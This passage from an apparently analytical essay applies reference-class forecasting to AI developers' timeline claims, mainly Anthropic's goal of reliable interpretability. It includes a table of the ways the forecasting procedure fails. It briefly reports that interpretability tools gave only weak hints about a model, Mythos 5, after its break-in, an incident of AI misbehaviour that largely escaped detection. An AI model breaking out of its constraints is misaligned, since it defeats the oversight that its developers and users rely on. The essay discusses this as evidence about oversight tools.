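The third class is the closest in time, but it seems too favourable. Most of the six goals were for reports, plans or prototypes due within ten months, and Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met them. The company retired the alignment goal, which is the one that most resembles reliable interpretability.

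Kahneman and Tversky combine a forecaster's own estimate with the class by starting from the class average and moving towards the estimate by a fraction ρ, which measures how well such forecasters can tell cases apart. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000 and ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. The same method, applied to logarithms, gives *m* = 2 when the class median is 4, the developer's own estimate is 1 and ρ is 0.5. To justify a ρ of 0.5, the developer would have to pick which of two such goals will slip further about 75% of the time. If it can do so only 60% of the time, ρ is 0.2 and *m* is 3.

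An *m* between 2 and 4 seems reasonable. A forecaster who accepted that range might publish a 10% chance, to be reviewed in January 2028.

### What would move *m* and *s*

A blind test in which interpretability tools helped people find nine out of ten planted flaws would lower *m* sharply and nearly settle the question. Weaker evidence should change *m* less. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that all of the company's recent system cards, its reports on new models, contain evidence from interpretability. This shows that the tools are useful, but not that they catch most problems. The tools gave only weak hints about Mythos 5 after its break-in.

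Amodei's own forecast of five to ten years for reliable diagnosis corresponds to ratios of 1.9 to 3.7 for the goal, if the two abilities are similar enough. This is decent support for an *m* of at least 2, since Amodei has good reason to be optimistic.

The best argument for a lower *m* is that AI may speed up the research. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. On Amodei's five-year estimate, about 3.4 years of work remained in December 2026. To finish by the end of 2027, researchers would have to work more than three times as fast from then on.

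The spread *s* depends on how alike the cases are. For the lenient column of the pooled table it is about 2.0, or 1.4 without Papert. Leaving out the two Go forecasts as well lowers it to 0.7. If a claim's expected ratio is above 1, a larger *s* raises its chance of being met on time, because more of the curve falls below the deadline. With *m* = 4, raising *s* from 1 to 2 increases that chance, as judged at the outset, from 8% to 24%. The chance of an extremely long delay rises too, so a larger *s* is not good news for the developer.

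Forecasters tend to make *s* too small. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the value was typically outside more than a quarter of the time. Knowing more about the particular case also narrows the range less than people expect. With ρ at 0.4, the range should shrink by only 8%.

The model assumes that every claim eventually comes true, which is certainly too generous. If 40% of such goals never succeed, as Fox estimated for textbook teams, the 24% for *m* = 2 falls to about 15% before any correction for the time that has passed.

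### A claim of difficulty

The same formula works for a claim that an ability is far away, if the claim has a date. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that AI systems will not run their own alignment research projects, without human direction, for another ten years. If *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, the chance that the ability arrives before December 2036 is Φ(0.69), or 76%.

For planning, the early part of the curve matters more. Under the model, there is an 18% chance of arrival within two years, which is a ratio of 0.2 or less. A government that heard "ten years" and prepared nothing would run a nearly one-in-five risk of being unprepared for an arrival by the end of 2028.

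There is less evidence for this *m* than for claims of ease, because sceptics rarely gave dates. The ratios for Hut, Coulom and the 2016 survey's forecast about theorems are all around 0.2, which would raise the 76% to 95%. But all three concern games or mathematics, where a program can check its results. Michie's 1972 survey has a ratio above 1.3, and a class with a median of 1.3 would lower the chance to 40%. A value of 0.5 is a compromise, and a higher one is probably better for forecasting a physical skill.

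### How the procedure fails

| Mistake | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A vague criterion | Two careful scorers get very different ratios for the same claim | Dostert's translation forecast scores 1.9 or 14 |
| A class chosen to suit the answer | Another reasonable class gives a very different probability, and the forecaster reports only one | The interpretability goal had a chance of 4%, 12% or 50% when Anthropic set it |
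| Open claims left out | Every case in the class is a success | Dropping the four open claims from the strict column cuts the median from about 5 to 1.7 |
| A change of method ignored | Recent ratios in the class differ sharply from older ones, or the new claim relies on a method that none of the old cases used | Coulom's years of tournament results came from Go programs without deep neural networks |
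| A moved deadline | The starting date of the claim is later than its first announcement | Anthropic's security inventory scores 4.2 from its first deadline and 1.0 from its revised one |

Leaving out open claims can make the forecast far too optimistic. With *s* = 1, a median of 1.7 gives a new claim a 30% chance of success on time, while a median of 5 gives it about 5%. The mistake is easy to make by accident, because abandoned projects, unlike finished ones, often leave no date to look up.

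Missing a change of method is the hardest of these mistakes to catch in time, because the change has already happened by the time several recent ratios differ from the older ones. A forecaster can at least check whether a new method has recently solved a related problem, as neural networks had done for vision two years before Coulom made his forecast about Go.

The procedure can also fail because the people it corrects respond to it. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that sponsors may submit low estimates when they know officials will add to them. Similarly, a developer that expects everyone to triple its timelines could announce earlier dates. Its new ratios would be higher than those in the class, and a forecaster who kept using the old median would be too optimistic.
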